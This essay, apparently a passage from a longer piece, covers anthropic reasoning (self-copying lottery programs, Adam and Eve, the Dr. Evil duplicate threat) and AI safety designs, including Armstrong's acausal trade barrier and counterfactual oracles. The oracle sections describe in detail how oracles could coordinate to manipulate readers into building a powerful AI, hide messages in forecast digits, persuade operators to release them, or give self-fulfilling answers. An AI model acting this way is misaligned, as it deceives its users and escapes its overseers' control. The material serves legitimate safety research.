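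1,000,000,000 / 1,000,999,999 ≈ 0.999.

So it seems the program should expect to see a win when it wakes. Yudkowsky considers several responses and finds none satisfactory. One could accept that a little computing power lets the program steer its own future. One could deny that copies add any weight, but then, in a universe large enough to contain a copy of everything, a brain formed briefly by chance would count as much as any number of ordinary observers with the same experiences. One could also deny that any later run is the program's own future in a meaningful sense, but Yudkowsky replies that a selfish person would still have reason not to jump off a cliff.

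According to Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom answers that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This seems to break the rules of probability, since a program that has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen. Quantum branching avoids the problem because splitting and merging branches leaves their total weight unchanged, but Yudkowsky sees no clear way to apply a similar rule to copies on ordinary computers, where the number of processors can go up or down.

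The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives figures that match Bostrom's answer. Before the draw, there is one run whether the ticket wins or loses, so the probability of a win is one in a million. After the draw, a run that has not yet seen the result weights a win by the billion copies it would produce, and gives it a probability of 0.999. After the copies merge, there is again one run in either case, so a run that knows they have merged but doesn't know the result goes back to one in a million. The program can accept all three figures in advance because they are the beliefs of runs in different situations, much as a thirder Beauty knows on Sunday what her credence will be on Monday.

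Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the probability of a win depends on the reference class. If the class contains only runs after the draw, a win has a probability of one in a million for a run that has not yet seen the result. If it also contains the run before the draw, and there are no other observers, the copying script lowers the probability of a win for that earlier run to about two in a quadrillion. This is because the chance of being the run before the draw is one in a billion if the lottery is won but one in two if it is lost.

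### Adam and Eve

A program that follows SSA with this reference class can make a win look likely before the draw by arranging to be copied after a loss. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* describes cases with this structure. In one, Adam and Eve are the only two people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't want to go hunting, so he and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Adam is then confident that the deer will come, so he stays in bed.

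Suppose that having a child would eventually lead to two billion people in total. Under SSA, the chance of being one of the first two people is 1 if the deer comes and one in a billion if it doesn't. The odds in favour of the deer are therefore about 0.0001 to 0.000000001, or 100,000 to 1. In another of Bostrom's cases, Eve uses the same method to "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

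The result depends on Adam treating himself as a random member of a class that includes all his possible descendants, even though he knows he came first. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) explains why one might reason this way. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people in other cells. Under SSA, someone who finds that she is in cell 1 should assign tails a probability of 100/101, because she was certain to be in that cell if the coin landed tails but had only a 1% chance of being there if it landed heads. Adam applies the same reasoning to an event that has not yet happened. John Leslie objects that such reasoning works only if the future is as good as determined, but Bostrom disagrees.

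SIA removes the effect, because it raises the probability of the world with more people by exactly the factor by which SSA lowers it. Leaving Adam's descendants out of his reference class also removes it. Bostrom favours a more general theory that allows the reference class to vary in this way.

For the lottery, the probabilities of a win are as follows, if the program's own runs are the only observers and all of them are in the reference class:

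| Script and assumption | Before the draw | After the draw, result unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Billion copies after a win, SSA | 2 in a quadrillion | 2 in a million |
| Billion copies after a win, SIA | 1 in a million | 0.999 |
| Billion copies after a loss, SSA | 0.998 | 1 in 2 million |
| Billion copies after a loss, SIA | 1 in a million | 1 in a quadrillion |

The ticket wins once in a million draws in every row. Bostrom discusses a similar case. Joe, the only observer so far, builds a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless a quantum device outputs a zero. The chance of a zero is 10%, but under SSA Joe should be almost certain of getting one. Bostrom argues that Joe can consistently believe both that the objective chance is 10% and that a zero is nearly certain, because objective chances don't reflect Joe's information about his own place among observers.

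Bostrom responds to the apparent psychic powers by arguing that Adam would be reasonable to expect the deer but would almost certainly be wrong. An outsider who knew the same facts about the world, but was not one of the people in question, would still put the chance of the deer coming at one in ten thousand. Given Adam's information, forming the intention is a sign that the deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. Bostrom adds that a good method of reasoning can mislead people in exceptional positions, such as the first two humans. He still finds the advice to Adam deeply counterintuitive, and treats it as a reason to look for a theory other than SSA with a universal reference class.

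The distinction between a sign and a cause matters when the agent has to choose. Bostrom imagines a world government that faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring. It resolves to increase the total number of humans enormously if any burst occurs. Under SSA, adopting this plan is strong evidence that the bursts will not occur, so evidential reasoning recommends it if the bursts would be bad enough. Under CDT, that evidence is no reason to adopt the plan, because population policy has no effect on distant stars. CDT becomes unstable only if one holds that a long enough run of coincidences would amount to causation. The government's guess about its own choice then affects whether it believes it can prevent the bursts, so it should choose whatever it first expects to choose.

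Armstrong leaves the Adam and Eve cases to a later paper, but one can apply his anthropic decision theory to them, using ordinary probabilities and Adam's utility function. Suppose Adam can buy a coupon that pays him 1 if the deer comes. The coupon is worth 1/10,000 to him if he is selfish, since he has no copies, and the same if he is an altruist who adds up everyone's welfare. Adam therefore doesn't bet as if the deer were likely in either case.

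Adam does bet that way if he is an altruist who averages welfare over everyone who ever lives. If the deer comes, a gain of 1 to him raises the average by 1/2, but if it doesn't, the same gain raises the average by one two-billionth. He therefore values a coupon that pays if the deer comes about 100,000 times as much as one that pays if it doesn't, which matches the odds under SSA. Armstrong finds the same pattern in bets on human survival and attributes it to a quirk of average utilitarianism. These bets don't imply that Adam should stay in bed, because the plan will almost certainly lead to billions of descendants and he should judge it mainly by how well they would live.

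### If only the witnesses change

One objection to all of these schemes is that they don't make the ticket any more likely to win. The scripts change only how many runs of the program observe the result. This objection is decisive if the program wants the prize for its owner, because the copies don't increase the prize and the deletion script leaves the owner without a working program in 999,999 cases out of a million.

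The objection is weaker against a program that cares about its own later runs, because the scripts change those runs. The table gives the expected value of each arrangement under three ways of valuing runs, counting a missing run as 0 in the sum.

| What the program values | No script | Deletion after a loss | Billion copies after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of later runs | 2.000008 | 0.00001 | about 10,002 |
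| Average within each world where it runs | 2.000008 | 10 | 2.000008 |
| Average over all later runs, pooled across worlds | 2.000008 | 10 | about 9.99 |

A program that values the sum wants more runs worth 10, and copying after a win produces them. But it has no special reason to wait for a win. A billion copies after a loss would be worth 2 each, for an expected total of about two billion, so if copying has no downside, the program should do it whether it wins or loses.

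A program that averages within each world gains nothing from copying, because a billion runs worth 10 each have the same average as one. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* considers a similar preference, in which an agent values its surviving copies by their average. This agent would not trade a chocolate bar now for two bars that a single copy would get after a win, because the expected return is 2 divided by a million trillion. Deletion differs from copying because it removes the losing worlds from the average.

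Only the pooled average gives the program a reason to make copies after a win but not after a loss. Pointing out that only the population of witnesses changes is no objection to such a program, because it cares about the share of its runs that are winners. One can still object to the preference itself, since a program that acts on it would pay for a billion copies without improving anyone's chance of winning.

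These figures also assume that every copy gets the full 10. If the extra 8 comes from spending the prize, a billion copies must share it, and each winning run is worth barely more than 2. The pooled average then hardly rises.

A program that cares only about its current run is like a Beauty who cares only about her current awakening. CDT gives it no reason to install the copying script, but EDT may if the program has no memory and can't tell whether the draw has happened. Suppose every run chooses whether to press a button, all runs choose alike, and the button installs the script only if the run before the draw presses it. Under SIA, the probability that the current run is a winner is about 0.998 if it presses and one in two million if it doesn't, so EDT recommends pressing. Under SSA, with only the program's own runs in the reference class, pressing raises the probability only from one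 in two million to one in a million. If a clock shows that the draw hasn't happened yet, the current run can't be a winner, so EDT also gives it no reason to press.

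## Two AI designs that tie reward to a random event

The lottery programs gained from a random event by arranging what would happen to them afterwards. Stuart Armstrong has proposed two AI designs in which the designer instead uses a random event, outside the AI's control, to remove a motive. The first rewards an AI only for the value it adds by being switched on, so it gains nothing from deals with AIs it can never meet. The second scores a question-answering system only when a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by steering its readers.

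### Clippy and Stapley

In acausal trade, agents that cannot interact help each other because each expects the other to do the same. The simplest case is cooperation with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Oesterheld argues that the idea has practical consequences if the universe is large enough to contain civilisations we will never meet, because taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us. According to *Acausal Trade*, the partners need not be similar, and neither has to know that the other exists. Each may have to estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists.

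Armstrong's example in *Acausal trade barriers* has two AIs with no causal connection. Clippy's utility p is the number of paperclips, and Stapley's utility s is the number of staples. An AI that cooperates makes 10 of the items the other wants. An AI that defects makes 1 of the items it wants itself. Both know all this, and they are identical except for their locations and goals. Clippy's utility is then:

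| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy defects | 11 | 1 |

Under CDT, Clippy defects, because defecting adds one paperclip whatever Stapley does. But two AIs that reason identically will choose identically, so if Clippy treats its choice as evidence about Stapley's, it expects 10 paperclips from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. More generally, if Stapley makes the same choice as Clippy with probability c, cooperating is worth 10c and defecting is worth 1 + 10(1 − c), so Clippy should cooperate whenever c is above 0.55.

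To break the deal, Armstrong supposes that an event X switches Clippy on and that X is almost certain to happen. If it fails, Clippy never runs. The designer then replaces p with

p′ = p − E(p | not X),

which is the difference rule applied to paperclips. Stapley's utility gets the same treatment with an event of its own. The comparison changes as follows:

- If both cooperate, there are 10 paperclips, all made by Stapley. Stapley can't observe X, so it would have made the same 10 if X had failed. Clippy's new utility is 10 − 10 = 0.
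- If both defect, there is 1 paperclip, made by Clippy. If X had failed, there would have been none. Clippy's new utility is 1 − 0 = 1.

Both AIs now defect. For a causal reasoner, the subtracted term is a constant, since nothing Clippy does affects what Stapley would make without it. But for an evidential reasoner, Clippy's choice is evidence about Stapley's choice whether or not X happens. Stapley's expected contribution therefore appears in both terms and cancels, leaving only the paperclips that Clippy makes. Defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 0 for every value of c. The chance that X fails can be as small as the designer likes, because the formula conditions on the failure and does not weight it by its probability.

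One commenter on the post said this shows only that whoever writes the utility functions can make the agents do anything. Armstrong answered that the subtraction removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade and keeps what it gains by acting directly. The designer doesn't have to remove the 10 by hand, and nobody has to know the terms of the trade.

The barrier also works when only one side has it. If Stapley doesn't know about the change and cooperates, and Clippy defects, Clippy ends up with 11 paperclips. But 10 of them would have existed without it, so its new utility is still 1.

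### Objections to the barrier

An agent that values its own impact needs to define which effects are its own. Armstrong's formula avoids defining "I", but commenters objected that it moves the difficulty to defining the event X. Armstrong replied that events are much easier to define than identities. X could fail, for example, if someone presses the start button and the AI doesn't come on. This is extremely unlikely, but one can still condition on it.

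Another commenter worried that an agent rewarded for its impact would replace other producers with subagents of its own. Suppose a factory would make 10 paperclips anyway. If Clippy's score were the number of paperclips that it and its subagents made, taking over the factory would raise the score from 1 to 11. Under p′, the takeover wouldn't raise the score, because the factory's 10 paperclips also exist in the world where X fails and are subtracted, leaving 11 − 10 = 1. Armstrong replied in general terms that X concerns whether anyone switched the agent on, so later events don't change the baseline. Clippy would still have reason to take over the factory if it could make the factory more productive, but the barrier was never meant to remove that motive.

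A more serious limitation is that the other party must act the same way whether or not X happens. Suppose Stapley could check whether Clippy was on, and made paperclips only if it was. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 10 − 0 = 10 to Clippy, making the deal worthwhile again. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong draws a related distinction between a copy in another universe and a copy in the next room. The barrier works only against the first, because copies in neighboring rooms will interact after they have decided. A partner who will later learn whether Clippy was running can make its help depend on that.

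Armstrong later found that simulation creates the same problem even between agents in separate universes. If Clippy is a simulation, X is an event inside the simulation, and the simulators can see it. They can promise a reward that arrives only if Clippy is on and does what they want, and the subtraction doesn't cancel it. The problem arises as long as Clippy can't rule out being in a simulation, even if it isn't in one.

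Suppose Clippy thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation whose builders will give it 100 paperclips for making staples. Making staples has an expected value of 0.1 · 100 = 10 paperclips, while making a paperclip itself has a value of 1, so Clippy makes staples. If it is in fact in the real world, a distant party has changed its behaviour without any causal contact.

Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI care less about worlds that look simulated. In one version, the AI values human flourishing only in a universe that roughly obeys the known laws of physics, limits how fast information can travel, and will last for trillions of years. A simulation detailed enough to qualify would be as good as real, and the people in it would matter morally. But the AI would be useless in any world that didn't meet these conditions. If a voice came from every electron, the AI would attribute it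 to an unlikely quantum fluke. Armstrong therefore prefers to multiply the utility of each world w by a weight r(w), which is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for miraculous or plainly simulated ones. The AI could then still act sensibly in a strange world once it had enough evidence that it was in one.

If r is 0.001 for the simulation in the example, making staples is worth 0.1 · 0.001 · 100 = 0.01, and making a paperclip is worth about 0.9, so Clippy ignores the offer. If it is in the simulation, it ends up with 1 paperclip when it could have had 100. Armstrong accepts that any solution must have this drawback, because an AI that acts as if it were not in a simulation will do badly if it is in one.

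As long as the AI can't affect r(w), the weights are equivalent to lower prior probabilities for simulated worlds. If it can affect r(w), the zero point of its utility matters again. An AI that expects negative utility would gain by making its world look less real, since a small weight brings a loss closer to 0. Armstrong also wants utility to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that an enormous promised reward can't outweigh a tiny r(w).

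### An answer that counts only if nobody reads it

An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. A trusted oracle that predicts a fall in share prices may cause people to sell, and an oracle scored on accuracy may then have a reason to choose answers that make themselves true. Proper scoring rules, the usual tools for rewarding honest forecasts, don't prevent this. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast does affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast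 has limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the report match the beliefs as closely as one likes, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make a deliberately pessimistic assumption: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible outputs would persuade people to release it, which would give it the highest possible reward. Their counterfactual oracle removes the attraction of that output. After the oracle has answered, a random event E, which they call an erasure, sometimes hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives 0 and the operators shut it down before anyone reads what it wrote. Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer, S a proper scoring rule and I a variable that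 equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

and its expected value is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. Nobody reads the answer when E happens, so the answer can't affect F there. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the value the oracle would expect if nobody ever saw its forecast. A message that brought about its release would do so only in worlds where its reward is already fixed at 0.

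In the terms used for the caller example, the oracle has preferences only if its answer is erased. It can't affect the probability of erasure, so the fixed-value and conditional-average rules agree, and it doesn't matter how the designer values the worlds where people read the answer. This would change if the oracle could tamper with the random event. An oracle rewarded with minus the squared error, a common score that is never above 0, would then prefer to be read. One with scores above 0 would prefer to be erased.

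Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if investors saw no forecast. If they saw one, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts investors read did not. For a company that would have earned 6, the counterfactual forecast is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The forecast that comes true when published is 10.5, since 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle is less accurate when its forecasts are read, but it has no incentive to influence its readers.

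The questions must also have answers that an automatic system can score after an erasure. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works, the answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Each erasure leaves the users without an answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning.

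*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, in machine learning, an erasure amounts to selecting an episode for training. Because episodes are selected at random after the system has answered, it can't tell which ones will be used for training, so good behaviour in training should carry over to the rest. According to the post, this may not be enough to make the design safe. For instance, the oracle may predict that a hostile party will one day control its training signal, and give answers that suit that party.

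### Two oracles that reason alike

Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is erased. Users may do this because they still want an answer, and the first oracle can foresee it. Its best answer is then a forecast of a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the design was meant to remove.

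Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe two laboratories that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer but people do read the other's. In the company example, if investors react to whichever forecast they see, each oracle's best forecast is 4.2 + 0.6 times the other's. Starting from 6, the forecasts rise to 7.8, then to 8.88, and settle at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that a single counterfactual oracle avoids. Neither oracle needs to reason about copies or evidence for this to happen, because each is only forecasting accurately the world in which it gets a score.

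Oracles that do reason about each other can also coordinate to manipulate people. In one of Armstrong's examples, each of two oracles can send an honest answer or a manipulative one, and each has an independent erasure event. If people read a manipulative message, they build a powerful AI, which arranges events so that the other oracle's manipulative message is the best answer.

Some illustrative numbers show the pay-offs. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 if no such AI exists and 0 if one does, while a manipulative message scores 0 if no such AI exists and 10 if one does. Each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure. An oracle cares only about cases in which its own answer is erased, and in 99% of those, people read the other's answer. Its expected score in the cases it cares about is:

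| This oracle's message | Other oracle honest | Other oracle manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 0.08 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 9.9 |

If the two oracles reason alike and treat their choices as linked, they compare 8 with 9.9 and both send the manipulative message. Each one manipulates people in a world where it has no stake, in exchange for manipulation in a world where it does. Because of the same indifference that kept a single oracle from steering its readers, the oracles give up almost nothing in this exchange. They lose something only when both answers are erased, because then nobody builds the AI. They could also hide the message in the last digits of an otherwise accurate forecast, which would barely lower their scores.

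Causal reasoning is only a partial defence. A CDT oracle is honest if it expects the other oracle to be honest, but if it expects manipulation, it does better by joining in. Suppose the other oracle follows functional decision theory (FDT) and commits to the manipulative message. A CDT oracle that can read the other's code will see this, compare 0.08 with 9.9, and send its own manipulative message. It is also hard to know which theory an oracle follows. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal reasoners by default, because the outcomes in the training data don't depend on the oracle's predictions. But for the same reason, an oracle that reasons acausally would give the same answers in training.

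Designers could instead use a single erasure event for both oracles. A manipulative message would then always score 0, because people would never read one oracle's answer while the other's was erased. Armstrong points out that the oracles would have to be sure of this. An oracle that suspects there are others elsewhere, with separate erasures, could send a message that creates an AI to search for them and reward any that would have done the same. Erasing answers more often also helps. With these numbers, manipulation no longer raises an oracle's expected reward once each oracle's chance of erasure reaches 20%, but the users then lose a fifth of their answers.

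The AI that the messages create exists in the same world as the oracles and can find out what each of them did, so the barrier that separated Clippy from Stapley doesn't help the oracles' owners.

### Refusing every deal

Armstrong's response is a decision theory for oracles that rejects all such deals. It combines FDT with CDT in two steps:

1. The oracle supposes that it will give some default output, such as a blank message. Like an FDT agent, it works out what every agent whose reasoning is linked to its own would do in that case.
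2. It then holds the behaviour of those agents fixed and chooses the output with the best causal effects for itself.

In the example, a blank message creates no AI, so the other oracle gains nothing by manipulation and answers honestly. The best reply to an honest oracle is an honest answer, which scores 8 rather than 0. The offer of 9.9 never comes up, because the oracle doesn't count its own choice as evidence that the other will accept.

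The oracle reaches this result by supposing that it sends a blank, which is false because it goes on to send an answer. Another agent can exploit this. If the other oracle would send a manipulative message whatever happened, the manipulation is already present at the end of step 1, and the best reply is to join in. The other oracle therefore has an incentive to look immovable, as hostage-takers do. Armstrong's oracle has to recognise such a commitment as a bargaining move, even when some earlier agent built the other oracle to be stubborn. An FDT agent has a harder version of this task because it wants to accept trades and reject extortion, whereas Armstrong's oracle treats both as if nobody had proposed them.

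Armstrong doesn't recommend the theory for other purposes. An agent that follows it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, defects against its own copy, and would have reason to build a successor that follows some other theory. The agent also has to know which oracle it is. If it doesn't, it is choosing for every oracle it might be, which links their answers again. Armstrong suggests telling it to act as the oracle in this box, at this time, answering this question. A commenter doubted that this instruction identifies a particular oracle, because a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle with the same inputs and training data, including the instruction.

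*Open Problems with Myopia* groups this proposal and the earlier barrier under "dumb decision theory". An agent with such a theory would always defect against its copies, never wonder which instance it was, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. One commenter guessed that building an AI like this would be about as hard as giving it the right goals. Another was more hopeful and argued that common reinforcement learning methods already favour defection between reward-seeking agents if their training includes similar situations.

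Another approach changes the scoring but not the decision theory. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that two or more predictors have no incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes if they compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, in which one predictor's gain is always another's loss. It also proves that no other kind of joint scoring achieves this. Two oracles in a zero-sum game always have the same combined score, so they can't both gain by exchanging manipulative messages. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes, even where doing so would otherwise have been rewarded. When a model had already learned to influence outcomes, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did.

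### Recent work on answers that people do read

Counterfactual answers avoid influence by describing a world in which nobody reads them. Several papers from 2026 instead study predictions that people read. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data, deploy it, and find that its predictions have changed the population it was meant to describe.

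*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in people. In one of its experiments, 201 participants repeatedly chose between one-boxing and two-boxing, as in Newcomb's problem, while an AI predicted their choices. The predictions followed a fixed policy that didn't respond to the participants' behaviour, but the participants' choices diverged depending on which policy they faced, so the predictions became more accurate. Someone who looked only at the success rate might have thought that the system was getting better at prediction.

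Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because their premise is false by the time anyone uses the answer. People who consult an oracle intend to read its answer and act on it, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes the wrong world. But if the oracle must instead give an answer that remains true once people have read it, several answers often qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, that becomes the true probability, and the same goes for 0.8 and 0.9. If the oracle is scored by squared error, the expected error is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. The score rules out 0.8 but leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied, so whatever breaks the tie determines whether the startup is likely to fail or likely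 to succeed.

In Heitzig's solution, a fixed rule determines the set of probabilities the oracle reports, so the oracle has nothing left to choose. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people narrowed it down in some way and acted on the narrower answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set, and a standard theorem about ordered sets guarantees that one exists. For simple questions, if the reaction is well behaved, one end of the smallest such interval is the value that would result if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling answer people would reach from there by asking repeatedly. With a baseline of 0.4, the founder would hear "between 0.1 and 0.4". The same construction gives a forecast of 6 to 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6.

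This removes the oracle's discretion, but the designer still has some. The founder's interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because no one starting from 0.4 would reach them. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and treats the choice between the two rules as a real modelling decision.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to train a predictor that has no stake in outcomes. Their system learns to estimate the probability of statements about the world from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it answers affects its training. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it treats each possible answer as an intervention, as CDT does, and not as evidence. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses among them by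 criteria that people wrote and can audit.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor could cause serious harm only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the possible predictors do this, and that no training signal favours them. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C measures how much training can increase that share. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, which they argue but do not prove. Their guarantee is for a single predictor, and they leave the interaction of several to future work, so it doesn't cover the two-oracle case.

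### What a random condition leaves open

Neither Clippy nor the counterfactual oracle can change the probability of the event its reward depends on, so neither has a causal reason to behave like the program that balked on B in order to be called on A. But each agent's choice is still evidence about what similar agents do. The barrier in Clippy's design subtracts the gains this evidence would bring. The oracle's reward has no such subtraction, so one other oracle that reasons the same way and has a separate erasure event is enough to restore the motive.

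In its trade, Clippy gives up a paperclip in the world it cares about, while an oracle that sends a manipulative message gives up an honest score only when both answers are erased. In the example, the oracle's expected loss is 0.08, and it gains 1.98 from the remaining cases. Deals between oracles should therefore be harder to prevent than deals between agents like Clippy.

The oracle is easier to test than the barrier because erasures really happen, and each one shows how accurate the oracle is when nobody reads its answer. The barrier relies on the AI's estimate of what would have happened if X had failed. The designer has made that failure almost impossible, so the estimate can hardly ever be checked against a real outcome. For the same reason, users give up almost nothing by using the barrier.

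The agent also can't learn from a random condition which of its runs it is in. A commenter on the post about random selection describes an oracle that cares only about its score in the current episode. Its answers might lead people to run many "luckier" copies of it, for which the right answer is easy to find. If the oracle reasons evidentially, it has the same motive to bring this about as the program with no memory had to press the copying button, because the current run is then more likely to be a lucky one. Training would penalise this behaviour in a scored episode, but an oracle could have the disposition without ever showing it there.

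## Simulated copies: when others choose where an agent is run

If an agent can't tell which of its runs it is in, other people can influence it by running copies of it and rewarding or punishing what the copies do. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives an example. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, whose messages are always true, tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

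The Force can't reach the real Dr. Evil, so the threat gives him a reason to surrender only if he might be Dup. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be Dup as the real Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender.

### The argument for equal credence

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but Dup has the same memories. Elga compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, who wakes twice in one night in the locked boot of his car. Like Beauty after tails, O'Leary has forgotten the first awakening by the second, so he can't tell that an awakening is the first just because he remembers no earlier one.

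Under Elga's principle of Indifference, an agent should give equal credence to possibilities that belong to the same possible world, differ only in who one is or what time it is, and feel exactly alike. The principle applies to Hartry Field's example of a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If there are many such brains, he should be confident that he is one of them. The principle doesn't require someone without such evidence to think it as likely as not that they are a brain in a vat, because that hypothesis describes a different possible world from the one they take themselves to live in.

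To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and that Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel the same. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al faces four possibilities: heads or tails, combined with being Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credences:

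1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. The probability of heads, given that he is Al, is 10%.
3. The probability of heads, given that either he is Al and the coin landed heads or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, is 10%.

By claim 2, "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and by claim 3, so is "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of 45%, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore assign a 50% probability to being Al.

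Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a version in which Al wakes up only if the coin lands heads and the duplicate only if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Somebody was going to wake with these experiences however the coin landed, so Elga holds that waking is no evidence about the coin and that whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 10%. If Al could trust his memories, whoever woke up would be confident of heads, even though heads had only a 10% chance.

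Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that Elga's argument is circular, because his claim about the coma case is justified only if one already accepts Indifference.

### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), also rejects the step about the coma. He relies on a distinction, from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, between what Knight called risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Nobody has good reason to give a particular probability to a war, or to a given price of copper in twenty years, so these are uncertain. Weatherson thinks Al faces uncertainty about who he is, and that Elga treats it as risk.

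New information can turn a risk, which has a definite probability, into an uncertainty, which does not. In Weatherson's example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, later learns that his horse won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Before, she could give each number a probability of 1/6, but now her view of the die depends on her view of the horses, for which she has no definite probabilities. Similarly, Al learns on waking from the possible coma that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it at 10%.

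Weatherson proposes that Al assign the same range of credence, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1, to being Al and to being the duplicate, which still treats the two possibilities alike.

Weatherson also argues that Indifference has strange consequences when the number of duplicates has no limit. Suppose Dr. Evil captures Odysseus and rolls a die. On a 6, he tortures Odysseus. On any other number, he releases him, makes two duplicates of Odysseus as he was on arrival, and rolls again to decide whether to torture both or make two duplicates of each. This continues until he tortures someone. Each prisoner has a 1/6 chance of torture on the next roll. But if there are 1, 3 or 7 prisoners in all, Dr. Evil tortures 1, 2 or 4 of them, and the proportion is above half whatever the total. Indifference therefore implies that, given any total, each prisoner should assign torture a probability above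 1/2. A defender of Indifference can escape the contradiction by denying that a probability above 1/2 in every case implies a probability above 1/2 overall. Weatherson finds that inference more plausible than Indifference, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

### Whether Dr. Evil should surrender

Suppose Dr. Evil loses 10 units of utility if he is tortured and 6 if he abandons his plan. If c is his credence that he is Dup, then under causal decision theory (CDT) he should surrender when 10c > 6(1 − c), or c > 0.375. He should therefore surrender if c = 1/2. He should also surrender at every credence in Weatherson's narrower range, 0.4 to 0.6, but a range of 0.2 to 0.8 includes credences on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't settle what he should do.

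Evidential decision theory (EDT) can give a different answer, because his choice is evidence about what the other man does. Suppose he wants the Earth destroyed whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. Surrendering is then a sure sign that the plan fails, a loss of 6, while refusing carries an expected loss of 5 from torture, so he should refuse. If he cares only about what happens to him, and would lose interest in the plan if he were Dup, the expected loss from surrendering falls to 3 and he should surrender.

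Before the message came, Dr. Evil was sure who he was and didn't care about duplicates. If he had chosen a policy then, to follow whatever he read later, he would have chosen to refuse. If the Force could foresee this, it would have had little reason to make Dup.

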